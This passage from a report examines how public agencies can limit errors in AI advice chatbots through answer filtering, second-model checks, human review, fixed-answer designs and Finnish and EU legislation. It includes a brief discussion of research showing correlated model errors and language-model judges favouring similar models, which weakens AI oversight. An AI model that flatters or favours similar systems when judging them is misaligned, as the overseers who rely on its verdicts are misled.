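The guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose three quarters of the questions come from people with one benefit, and 98 percent of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. The other quarter come from people who combine benefits, and only 66 percent of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. The average is 90 percent, which meets the guarantee, but about a third of the answers to the second group contain an error.

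The guarantee also fails when real questions differ from the labelled ones, and citizens' questions tend to differ from those that officials write. It fails too when the law changes, because some of the labels may then be wrong. The agency would have no guarantee until it labelled a new sample.

Errors that the model repeats can make the filter useless even where the guarantee holds. If 15 of the 99 sample answers contain a false claim that recurs in all five resamples, any threshold high enough to remove those claims also removes everything else. The 90th threshold is then so high that the chatbot deletes every claim in every answer, and the guarantee still holds because an empty answer counts as free of errors.

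Deletion can also turn a complete answer into a misleading one. If all five resamples give the 200-euro limit but only two mention the exception for students, the filter keeps the limit and removes the exception. Every remaining claim is true, but a student who relies on the answer would not know to report the job.

### Why a second model is not an independent witness

An agency could ask a second model each question and distrust any answer the two disagree on. If the models made their mistakes independently, they would rarely agree on a wrong answer.

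*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one collection of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

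Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those, so comparing their answers would expose 97 of the first model's 100 errors. If both tend to get the hard questions wrong, they might be wrong together on 50 and, at the 60 percent rate, give the same wrong answer on 30, so the comparison would expose 70.

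Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. In simplified form, their measure is:

```
κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65 percent, of the questions. If they agree on 80 percent instead, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable. The same study found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

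Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, only 9.6 percent led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat that answer every time. This test is stricter because it required the second model to repeat the error consistently, and it used open questions rather than a choice of four answers. The result still shows that a second model can supply information that the first one lacks. When the researchers combined a probe on the first model with one on a second, the score for detecting self-consistent errors rose in every test, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Of the four second models they compared, a larger one from a different family helped most.

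Models that read the same documents are also more likely to make the same mistake, as five of the six chatbots in the election test did with Arizona's old deadline. If an agency gives two models the same page about income, both may well tell the student "No". To make the second model a more useful check, the agency would have to let it run its own search, ideally with a different search program, so that it might find the page about combining benefits.

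## What can human reviewers catch?

An official who reads the chatbot's "No" to the student with the weekend job knows facts that the page about income doesn't include, such as that people who work only at weekends are often students and that many students receive a grant. The official might hold back the answer and ask the student a question first. Whether the official does so depends on when they see the answer, what else is on the screen, and how many other answers are waiting.

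### Before delivery, after a flag, or afterwards

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every answer before the citizen sees it. The reviewer must know the subject, and sees the question, the draft and usually the retrieved passages. An error caught at this point never reaches the citizen. But an answer the chatbot could give in ten seconds now takes minutes, or until morning if the question comes at night. If a service has 300,000 conversations a year with one answer each, and each review takes five minutes, reviewing takes 25,000 hours a year, the working time of about 16 people.

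Alternatively, a person reviews only the answers that a checker has flagged. The reviewer has the same material, plus the specific claim that was flagged. Most citizens get their answers within seconds, and only those with flagged answers wait. The reviewer can still catch an error in a flagged answer before it causes harm. But the wrong answers that the checker passed have already gone out, and nobody is reviewing them.

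An agency can also let every answer go out and have staff later audit a sample, along with any answers that people complain about. Auditors have time to read the whole conversation. If the student was logged in, the auditors may also see from the case file that the student draws a grant. The Government Digital Service did a large review of this kind after its web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, scoring 419 conversations as well as single answers. By the time of an audit, the student may have gone two months without reporting the job and owe the agency money. The agency can warn the student only if it knows who asked, so an audit mostly protects later users, by revealing faults that staff can fix.

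### Supervisors who approve every draft

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, gives free advice on problems such as benefits, debt and housing. Its branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed a tool called Caddy with the British government's AI incubator and built human approval into it.

A client talks to an adviser, who may be a trainee. The adviser types a question to Caddy, which searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts a response with links. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how a supervisor then reads the draft, adds corrections or context, and approves or rejects it. According to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the response only if it is approved, and otherwise gets the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the matter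 to the client in person, and can ask about anything the question left out.

*Caddy*, the government's summary of the project, gives initial results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass 80 percent of the responses to advisers without revision, and the whole process took about four minutes. Before Caddy, it took ten minutes, according to Stanford Law School. Advisers with the tool were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

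The 80 percent is the share of Caddy's drafts that supervisors approved, including any wrong ones they missed. Stanford Law School misreads it as the share that were correct. Suppose 26 of 100 drafts are wrong and supervisors catch 20 of them. They approve 80 drafts, 6 of which are wrong. They would also approve 80 if only 20 drafts were wrong and they caught them all. Someone would have to check the approved drafts again to find out which case is closer to the truth, and the published summaries give no results from such a check.

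The team traced the rejected drafts partly to vague or incomplete questions and partly to the two permitted websites, which did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. Supervisors were scarce even before Caddy, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers without waiting for a supervisor. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that when an audience member suggested spending the money on training instead, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the supervisor's review as a crucial safeguard. Pearson also expected to automate the responses that were consistently correct. The team planned a bank of vetted answers for use without review, which would make Caddy more like a chatbot that gives pre-written answers.

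More than 40 offices now use Caddy. The AI incubator's page *Building better frontline services* says the tool "routes responses for human checks when needed", so supervisors may no longer see every draft. It also reports a 90 percent approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like the tool, not how often its answers are right.

### Trials at the Finnish Tax Administration

The Finnish Tax Administration has tried similar arrangements with its own staff. Its presentation *Verohallinnon tekoälyn muutosmatka* describes three trials under way in 2024.

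One chat tool searched the agency's work instructions, training material, public tax guidance and Finland's online collection of laws, then gave officials an answer with links to the sources. Officials checked every answer and remained responsible for what they told customers. Another tool transcribed telephone calls and drafted a summary of each, which the official could edit. Staff on one telephone line rated every summary in a spreadsheet for about a month.

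The remaining trial used ChatGPT to draft, condense and translate stored answers for the agency's existing chatbot. An official who knew the subject corrected each draft before publishing it. Section 6a seems to allow this use. Reviewing stored answers is also easier than reviewing live ones, which requires reading a new text every time. The official checks each stored answer once, with no customer waiting, and thousands of people may then read it.

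The tax agency, Verohallinto, planned to measure the speed and usability of the search tool's answers and whether ChatGPT sped up writing. It relied on officials to check accuracy, and reasoned that the content should cause no problems because an official reviews it. The presentation includes no measure of how many errors the officials missed.

### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how staff respond when a chatbot is wrong. In the study, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. Professional auditors of food stamp cases had verified the correct answers. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion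 for each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many of the suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

The suggestions helped on average. The control group got 49 percent of the questions right, and caseworkers with a chatbot got about 70 percent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points.

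Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 mostly difficult questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, the control group got 38 percent right. Caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion got 73 percent right, and those who saw a wrong one got about 20 percent right. On the easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Many caseworkers evidently got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without the suggestion.

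The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, whatever the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

Human reviewers can reject correct answers as well as miss wrong ones. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent, though they could have scored 100 percent by copying its answers.

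An agency's reviewers should do better than these caseworkers. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, and more than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. They were also choosing answers rather than comparing a draft with its source. But they took about 37 seconds per question, and real reviewers sometimes work faster. Consult, another tool from the British AI incubator, sorts the public's responses to government consultations by theme. In a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers spent 19 seconds on each response and left the tool's themes unchanged 73 percent of the time, according to the incubator's *Insights*. Sorting by theme is simpler than checking advice on benefits, so 19 seconds may have been enough.

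Nava, which built the chatbot that inspired the experiment, writes that careful guardrails prevent the chatbot from hallucinating. Gosciak and colleagues found that the chatbot answered 85 percent of their questions correctly, so a caseworker who relied on it for such questions would get a wrong suggestion about one time in seven.

Choosing the right reviewers is also hard. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), about a trial at the British education department, points out that such a tool saves no time on simple questions that staff can answer from memory, and that users have to be able to recognise inaccurate answers. Staff therefore gain most from the tool on questions they cannot answer themselves, where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

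### What the reviewer sees

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that showing reviewers an AI assistant's evidence without its verdict could help. In its experiments, people checked factual claims with an assistant, and the analysis covered the claims on which the assistant was least confident. Some versions of the assistant helped a great deal when the verdict was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. When people saw only the assistant's evidence and search results, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent on claims where the assistant's verdict was right, and did not change significantly on claims where it was wrong.

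An agency could try showing the reviewer the question and the passages first, and the draft only after the reviewer has written down an answer. Each review would take longer, and a reviewer who didn't already know the rule would still miss the exception for students if the search had not found it.

Fluent writing makes a wrong draft harder to catch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Several said that a fuller explanation made them more willing to rely on an answer. Participants often asked follow-up questions when they noticed an inconsistency, such as ChatGPT changing its answer to a repeated question. A reviewer who sees only one polished draft gets no such warning. An omission also creates no inconsistency, so the "No" to the student reads like a complete answer.

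Trust had a similar effect in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with people who used a chatbot to look up information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. People who rated their own familiarity highly also did worse when the first answer was wrong.

### Errors that seldom appear

As a chatbot improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it is rare, and others have replicated this many times. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers may miss at least 40 percent of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of the pictures or fewer.

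People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game about finding 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, a reviewer might catch a common mistake about reporting limits but overlook the one draft in a thousand that denies a right of appeal.

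Haste may be part of the cause. In one set of experiments, searchers who could correct their last response caught mistakes they had made by answering too quickly. But when Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, neither slowing people down nor having two people search together reduced the misses. Misses fell only when the researchers inserted short periods in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. This also led searchers to report more targets that were not there.

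An agency could copy that remedy by mixing drafts it knows are wrong into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. It could also use the results to estimate its reviewers' detection rate, but only for the kinds of error it planted. Practice on one kind of target seems to help little with others. All these experiments used pictures, and checking a draft against its source may work differently.

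### Do officials defer to machines?

Many governments rely on human review despite such findings. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require it and argues that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight. On this view, the requirement creates a false sense of security that leads agencies to adopt faulty systems, and the official assigned to check the system takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

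Some experiments have found less bias among officials. In one series, participants judged how well teachers performed, using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm's predictions did not sway people more than the expert's, either among ordinary citizens or in a later experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The citizens did follow a prediction more readily when it was unfavourable to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such bias, but they took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them more alert.

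*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trust an AI recommendation when it confirms their own professional judgement.

These results conflict with Green less than they seem to. Someone who trusts a machine no more than a human expert may still accept many mistakes from both. And an official who trusts whatever confirms their view will approve a draft that repeats their own misunderstanding of the rule. An agency needs to know what share of wrong drafts its reviewers stop, which experiments on trust do not measure. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, since neither the summaries of Caddy's trial nor the Finnish presentation gives that figure.

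### Invented court cases and a refunded report

Lawyers are accountable for what they file in court, and an invented case is one of the easiest errors to check, because a search of a legal database shows whether the case exists. Courts still receive many filings that cite invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court cases in which a party relied on material that AI had made up, typically fake citations. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

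Lawyers were responsible for only some of these. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These make up about two fifths of the American total, and most of the rest presumably concern people who represented themselves. The database gives no rate of missed errors either, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI text or how many invented cases lawyers removed in time.

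In some of these cases the review never took place. A petition to the Utah Court of Appeals in *Garner v. Kadince* cited a case called *Royer v. Nelson*, which existed only in ChatGPT's output. Charlotin records that an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT and that neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it. An agency that requires officials to approve every answer likewise has to make sure they read each one.

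Other people bear much of the burden when lawyers file AI-assisted briefs that contain errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that the errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. In the same article, Charlotin says that lawyers who file such briefs sometimes still win because they were right on the merits.

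Consultants have made the same mistake in work for governments. In December 2024 Australia's employment department commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The 237-page report cost 440,000 Australian dollars and appeared on the department's website on 4 July 2025. It cited academic works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, raised the alarm about the errors (Newsday, 2025).

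A corrected version replaced the report 13 weeks after publication. Tadros and Karp (2025) counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, agreed to a partial refund, and maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Fortune (2025) has since reported on invented research in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

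Outsiders found the errors in both the Utah petition and the Australian report. The opposing lawyers had a motive to check each case, Rudge knew the field, and they all had citations to look up. A student who receives a wrong "No" in a private conversation has no opponent checking the answer and probably no expert reading it. If the error is an omitted exception, there is also no false reference to find.

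### A checker and a reviewer together

An agency can combine an automated checker with officials who review what it flags. Suppose a checker sends 1,700 of 10,000 answers to officials, including 800 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The officials catch 70 percent of those 800, or 560, and correct them. The other 240 slip past. Together with the 200 that the checker never flagged, the agency delivers 440 wrong answers, and its error rate falls from 10 to 4.4 percent. In general:

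```
wrong answers delivered = N · w · (1 − d · r)
```

N is the number of answers, w the share that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, and r the share of flagged errors that the reviewers catch. Reviewing the 1,700 answers at five minutes each takes about 142 hours, or 15 minutes for each error caught.

The 70 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

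| Flagged errors that reviewers catch | Errors that slip past reviewers | Errors never flagged | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 640 | 200 | 840 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 70% | 240 | 200 | 440 |
| 90% | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The top row uses the rate at which the Los Angeles caseworkers found the right answer after a wrong suggestion. The bottom row shows that even perfect reviewers would still leave 200 wrong answers, because they never see those answers. The table also assumes that reviewers leave right answers unchanged. If they made 5 percent of the 900 right answers in the queue wrong, the agency would deliver 45 more wrong answers.

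Reviewing all 10,000 answers would take 833 hours. If officials still caught 70 percent of the errors, the agency would deliver 300 wrong answers instead of 440, and each additional error caught would take about five extra hours. But the officials would probably catch a smaller share, because only one in ten answers in the full set is wrong, compared with almost half in the flagged queue. Reviewing only the flagged answers catches 56 percent of all errors (0.8 × 0.7), so if the catch rate for the full set fell below that, more errors would get through despite the extra work.

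The flagged queue loses this advantage as the chatbot improves. If 1 percent of the answers were wrong, only 80 of the 1,070 flagged answers would be errors. Even if officials still caught 70 percent of those, they would spend about an hour and a half of work on each error caught.

An audit could catch some of the errors the checker misses. If 440 of 10,000 delivered answers are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about 22 of them, and reading the sample takes 42 hours. The audit would correct few answers, but if several of the 22 errors were caused by the same missing page, adding it could prevent many later errors.

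### Errors that people notice and checkers do not

A human reviewer can ask whether an answer makes sense for the citizen, which a support check cannot do. In CPAG's *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, a webinar for British advisers, Baljit Badesha of Nucleus Legal Advice described clients who arrive with their minds made up after searching online. Some want a debt relief order, a procedure that can free people on low incomes from their debts. A support check would pass an accurate description of these orders, but the advisers go back to the beginning and ask about the client's tenancy, landlord and local council, because the order could leave the client homeless.

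*Building better frontline services* reports that experts found the same kind of weakness in Medguard, a British research project in which an AI system reviewed patients' prescriptions. In 277 cases that experts examined, the system detected every known prescribing problem. But it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 47 percent of the cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's circumstances.

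Officials can also recognise an unfair result. Suppose the student followed the wrong "No" and now asks whether the money has to be paid back. According to the agency's page, people who fail to report income must repay, so a draft that repeats this rule is grounded and may well be true. An official who reads the earlier conversation will see that the student didn't report the income because of the agency's own chatbot, and can pass the case to someone who can waive the debt, if the law allows it.

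Finally, an official may know that a source is wrong. For example, one who has heard that the reporting limit rose last week can correct both the draft and the outdated page. But an official who has 19 seconds and only compares the draft with the page will approve the old figure.

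## What can an agency guarantee instead?

An agency can still guarantee that an official has read every text its chatbot shows. It can do this even when the chatbot uses a language model, as long as the model only chooses between approved texts or drafts new ones for staff to review. If the model writes to citizens directly, the agency can only make promises about its own conduct, such as how it will look for errors, how fast it will correct them and who will pay for any damage.

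### Letting the model choose a checked answer

Suppose a lawyer has approved 400 numbered texts for the housing allowance agency. When the student asks about the weekend job, a search program picks the 20 texts closest to the question. The language model receives the question and these texts, and must reply with the number of the text that answers the question, or with 0 if none does. Ordinary software checks that the reply is one of the permitted numbers and displays the text stored under it. If the model replies with anything else, such as an invented deadline, the software discards the reply and gives the agency's telephone number. The student therefore reads only approved wording, whatever the model replies.

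The model can still choose the wrong text, though it should handle "got a saturday job" better than a keyword rule would. A test of its choices can't cover every question either, but it is easy to mark. Once an official has recorded which text answers each test question, a program can check a thousand choices in seconds and repeat the check whenever the model changes.

A citizen can easily spot a text about the wrong benefit, but a wrong choice between two similar texts is more dangerous. If one text is for recipients with a student grant and the other is for those without, a student can't tell that the model picked the wrong one. The agency could reduce this risk by starting each text with its condition, for example "This applies if you do not receive a student grant."

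Norway uses this division of labour widely. According to Hallitus, about 100 Norwegian municipalities have a chatbot called Kommune-Kari, and the country's labour and welfare administration has one called Frida. In both, AI interprets the question and the answers are fixed in advance. Muni, a chatbot on the websites of 26 Danish municipalities, uses generative AI.

The price of the guarantee is coverage, because a chatbot with fixed answers has nothing to offer when no text fits. The figures below are invented, for 10,000 questions:

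| | Chooses checked answers | Writes its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 7,500 | 9,500 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 225 | 950 |
| Right answers | 7,275 | 8,550 |
| Questions without an answer | 2,500 | 500 |

The generative chatbot gives 1,275 more right answers and 725 more wrong ones. If an unanswered question does no harm, the generative chatbot is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for questions about opening hours, but probably not for questions about a reporting duty, where a wrong answer can leave someone in debt. But an unanswered question can also do harm, since the person may wait a long time on the telephone or guess.

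### What happened to Kamu

The Finnish Immigration Service's chatbot Kamu shows how low coverage can make a service fail even when its answers are sound. Experts at the agency wrote the answers, according to its *New chatbot answers questions about processing times and contact details* (2018). Kamu began with those two topics, as the title suggests, and later covered more, including the right to work and advice for employers. However, the agency's *Chatbot* told users that Kamu could not answer questions about their own situation.

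Yet people most often asked about the processing time and stage of their own applications, according to the Finnish Immigration Service's *Kamu the chatbot will no longer be available for use* (2024). Kamu replied with an estimated time that was also on the agency's website. For a while, until May 2024, it could also look up an application's place in the queue.

Kamu's technology supplier, boost.ai, reports an answer rate of 75 percent in its case study, *Finnish Immigration Service achieves doubled virtual‑agent traffic and 75% answer rate*. That figure comes from a company advertising its product, and it doesn't measure how many of the answers were right or useful. According to the same case study, the agency wanted a chatbot because its telephone line was answering only about a fifth of incoming calls.

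The agency closed Kamu on 31 October 2024, citing customer feedback and the development of AI. The 18-month period for older chatbots to comply with section 6a ended at the same time, though the agency did not mention the law. It directed customers to a processing-time page that gives the same estimate as Kamu did. When the answer to a question is a single number, a simple lookup is cheaper than any chatbot and avoids the errors a language model could make.

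Other chatbots had problems like Kamu's. When the Finnish government surveyed authorities in October 2025, respondents complained that chatbots with fixed answers took a lot of upkeep and frustrated customers. One authority had given up its chatbot because the benefits did not justify the cost. Another was considering doing the same and remarked that the contrast with generative AI kept growing.

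### Letting the model draft the answers

A language model can help an agency build a larger stock of checked answers by drafting them for officials to correct, as in the Finnish Tax Administration's trial with ChatGPT. If an official needed an hour to write an answer but only 20 minutes to correct a draft, 400 hours of work would produce 1,200 answers instead of 400.

The share of questions with an answer grows much more slowly than the number of texts. The first 400 texts presumably cover the most common questions, so adding 800 more might raise that share only from 75 to 85 percent. More texts also mean more near-duplicates for the model to confuse, and staff have to find every text that mentions the reporting limit when it changes.

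An official may also approve a fluent draft that omits the exception for students. The chatbot would then give the same incomplete text to everyone who asks, but a single correction would fix it for all later readers. When a model writes a new answer each time, correcting one answer does not fix later ones.

### Duties on the system in place of checked content

Finland may soon stop requiring authorities to verify the content in advance. On 4 June 2026 the government gave parliament a bill, HE 106/2026, that removes this duty because it does not suit advice that an AI system composes. Under the bill, an authority would have to:

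1. decide on and carry out measures, before launch, to ensure that the advice meets the requirements of the law;
2. assess, also before launch, how likely errors and omissions are, how they would affect customers, and whether the chatbot could discriminate;
3. monitor the advice during use, and act without delay if an error could endanger someone's legal protection or if the chatbot turns out to discriminate;
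4. document the main measures and name the people responsible for them;
5. tell users that they are not writing to a human, let them save the conversation, and offer them a way to get advice from a person.

Taken literally, the first duty would be as hard to meet as the present one, since nobody can ensure that every future answer is lawful. Hallitus explains that the law does not demand perfection, but an authority must have proper procedures for noticing and correcting errors. The authority must therefore take suitable measures, which might include checking the source material, confining the chatbot to tested topics, or having it decline when it lacks the information for a precise answer.

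To comply, the housing allowance agency might start with a test of 1,000 real questions. Suppose 4 percent of the answers are wrong, and half of these overlook a second benefit. The agency judges that this error can leave a person with a debt, so it has the chatbot ask about other benefits before answering any question about income. It then repeats the test, records the result and names an official to monitor this topic. A supplier may do the technical work, but the agency has to study the results and draw its own conclusions.

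The bill sets no maximum error rate. An agency whose model gets 4 percent of answers wrong might comply while one whose model gets 2 percent wrong does not, if the second agency has ignored a fault that causes serious harm.

The bill also takes a new approach to liability, the concern that led the drafters of section 6a to exclude language models. A named person would be responsible for carrying out the measures, not for the wording of an answer. If the model later wrote a wrong "No", an official who had arranged the tests and acted on them would presumably not have committed an offence, but one who received 20 complaints about that "No" and did nothing might have. The rules on officials' criminal liability would also cover public employees who are not officials, except that a court could not remove these employees from office.

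Finnish law is stricter about automated decisions, for which it requires officials to document and approve the rules the program follows. The government did not extend this requirement to advice, because such rules alone cannot steer a language model.

Few other countries have special legislation on this. In a survey of EU member states for the bill, twelve replied that they had no national rules on using AI or automation in authorities' dealings with the public. Only Hungary reported having such rules, and they mainly concern how the state organises a shared chatbot.

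### Objections to the bill

The government received 75 statements on its draft in the spring of 2026. Many respondents supported the aim with conditions. The Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL), for example, accepted wider use of AI provided that the law clearly secures legal protection, equality and accessibility (*Lausunto digitaalisista palveluista annetun lain (306/2019) 6 a §:n muuttamisesta*, 2026). The association Vastuullinen tekoäly ry (2026) wanted authorities to settle questions of responsibility before putting such systems into use.

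The most serious complaint was that the duties were vague. Hallitus reports in its summary that the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, the Chancellor of Justice, the association of municipalities and several others found at least some of the duties so general that an authority could not tell what it had to do. The Deputy Ombudsman and the Chancellor also wanted the government to work further on how liability falls on individual officials. The Tax Administration and the city of Helsinki, which would have to apply the law, thought the duties were general enough to be workable.

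In response, the government made the duties more detailed and added the current assessments of errors and discrimination. But the bill still lets each authority decide which measures are enough. The authority writes the list of measures, which helps determine what its officials can be blamed for. This protects officials from unexpected blame, but it also gives the authority a reason to promise little. A court or the Ombudsman would have to decide whether a short list was adequate, probably after something had gone wrong.

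The city of Turku, by contrast, considered the model harsh on the person named and wanted the supplier to share responsibility for quality. The draft would also have let an authority skip telling users that they were writing to a machine if this was obvious, but the government dropped that exception because other respondents objected.

The respondents also asked for a fuller account of the risks to citizens. The government now acknowledges that, if authorities neglect their duties, AI chatbots may make more errors than chatbots with fixed answers, or errors that are harder to notice. It adds that a human adviser's mistake seldom affects many customers, while a faulty chatbot can mislead everyone who asks about the same thing.

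The government counters that existing chatbots also misread questions, and that long waits for advice weaken people's legal protection too. The Tax Administration answered about 1.7 million telephone calls in 2024, and the social insurance institution Kela about 2.2 million. The comparison is reasonable, but the bill has no figures on how often human advisers, fixed answers and language models are wrong, so it can't show which would mislead the fewest people.

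### The bill in parliament

Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had already called for legislation on AI in public advice. In 2025 it required that any such law define responsibilities clearly enough for officials' liability to work as a real sanction. It took up the new bill in June 2026 and approved a list of experts to hear (Eduskunta, 2026). At that stage it had not proposed any changes.

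The committee was badly behind. Demokraatti's *Tämä kaikki jäi eduskunnalta tekemättä* (2026) reports that committee member Johannes Koskinen spoke of a record number of opinions to deliver. The government wants the law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that, so section 6a applies at least until the end of 2026. Finnish bills lapse if parliament has not dealt with them by the next election, in April 2027. An Estonian bill from 2022 that would have given people the right to deal with an official instead of a chatbot lapsed this way.

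Even if the bill passes, chatbots already in use would stay under section 6a until the authority makes more than minor changes to them. Updating the stored answers counts as minor, but switching to a different technology does not.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less of an ordinary advice chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require the answers to be correct. Based on the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the Finnish government thinks that an authority could probably never rely on the exception for obvious cases.

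The act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to a benefit. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules will usually not count as high-risk, but one that tells the student "you are entitled to 310 euros" may. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must, with some exceptions, assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal is part of the simplification package discussed in Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2026 vp* (2026), an opinion of the Constitutional Law Committee.

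### Who bears the loss from wrong advice

An authority's duty to correct its chatbot does not compensate someone who has already followed a wrong answer. A citizen normally cannot appeal against advice, as they could against an official decision.

Suppose a Finnish chatbot wrongly tells someone that they can claim an allowance for the whole past year, and they lose 900 euros by waiting. Because the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property, the Tort Liability Act requires a public body to compensate for it only if it arose in the exercise of public authority or if there are especially weighty reasons. Hallitus notes that courts have not generally regarded advice as an exercise of public authority, citing a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, although rulings from 1989 and 2022 went the other way. Even where advice does count, the public body owes nothing if it met reasonable standards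 for the task. The person would therefore probably bear the loss.

In 2023 a working group at the Ministry of Justice proposed making public bodies liable for financial loss caused by wrong information. The government left this out of the new bill, arguing that any such change should apply to all information from public bodies, not only to chatbots. That is a fair point about drafting, but in the meantime citizens bear the loss. The State Treasury still expects that the bill may lead to more claims for damages.

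The student with the weekend job has a different remedy. Because the agency is demanding money back, the student can invoke the protection of legitimate expectations, a principle of Finnish administrative law that requires an authority to respect expectations the legal order justifies. The authority's own advice can create such expectations.

The government's account of this principle is not entirely consistent. It cites a Supreme Administrative Court ruling, KHO:2006:90, as an example of how wrong advice can give a person protection. Elsewhere it cites a 2018 ruling for the view that expectations cannot rest on unlawful advice. Wrong advice about a legal duty is nearly always unlawful in some sense, so it is unclear whether the student would be protected.

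The rest of the explanation suggests who may be protected. The person must have acted in good faith, so anyone who fed the chatbot false information or manipulated it is not protected. Clearly unlawful advice gives no protection either. But the government recognises that some hallucinations are too subtle for a customer to reasonably be expected to notice. The "No" to the student was one of these, since it repeated a real limit from a real page. The student would have a decent but not certain argument for keeping the money. The saved conversation would be the main evidence, which is why the bill keeps the right to save it.

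A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot wrote that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have read the correct page.

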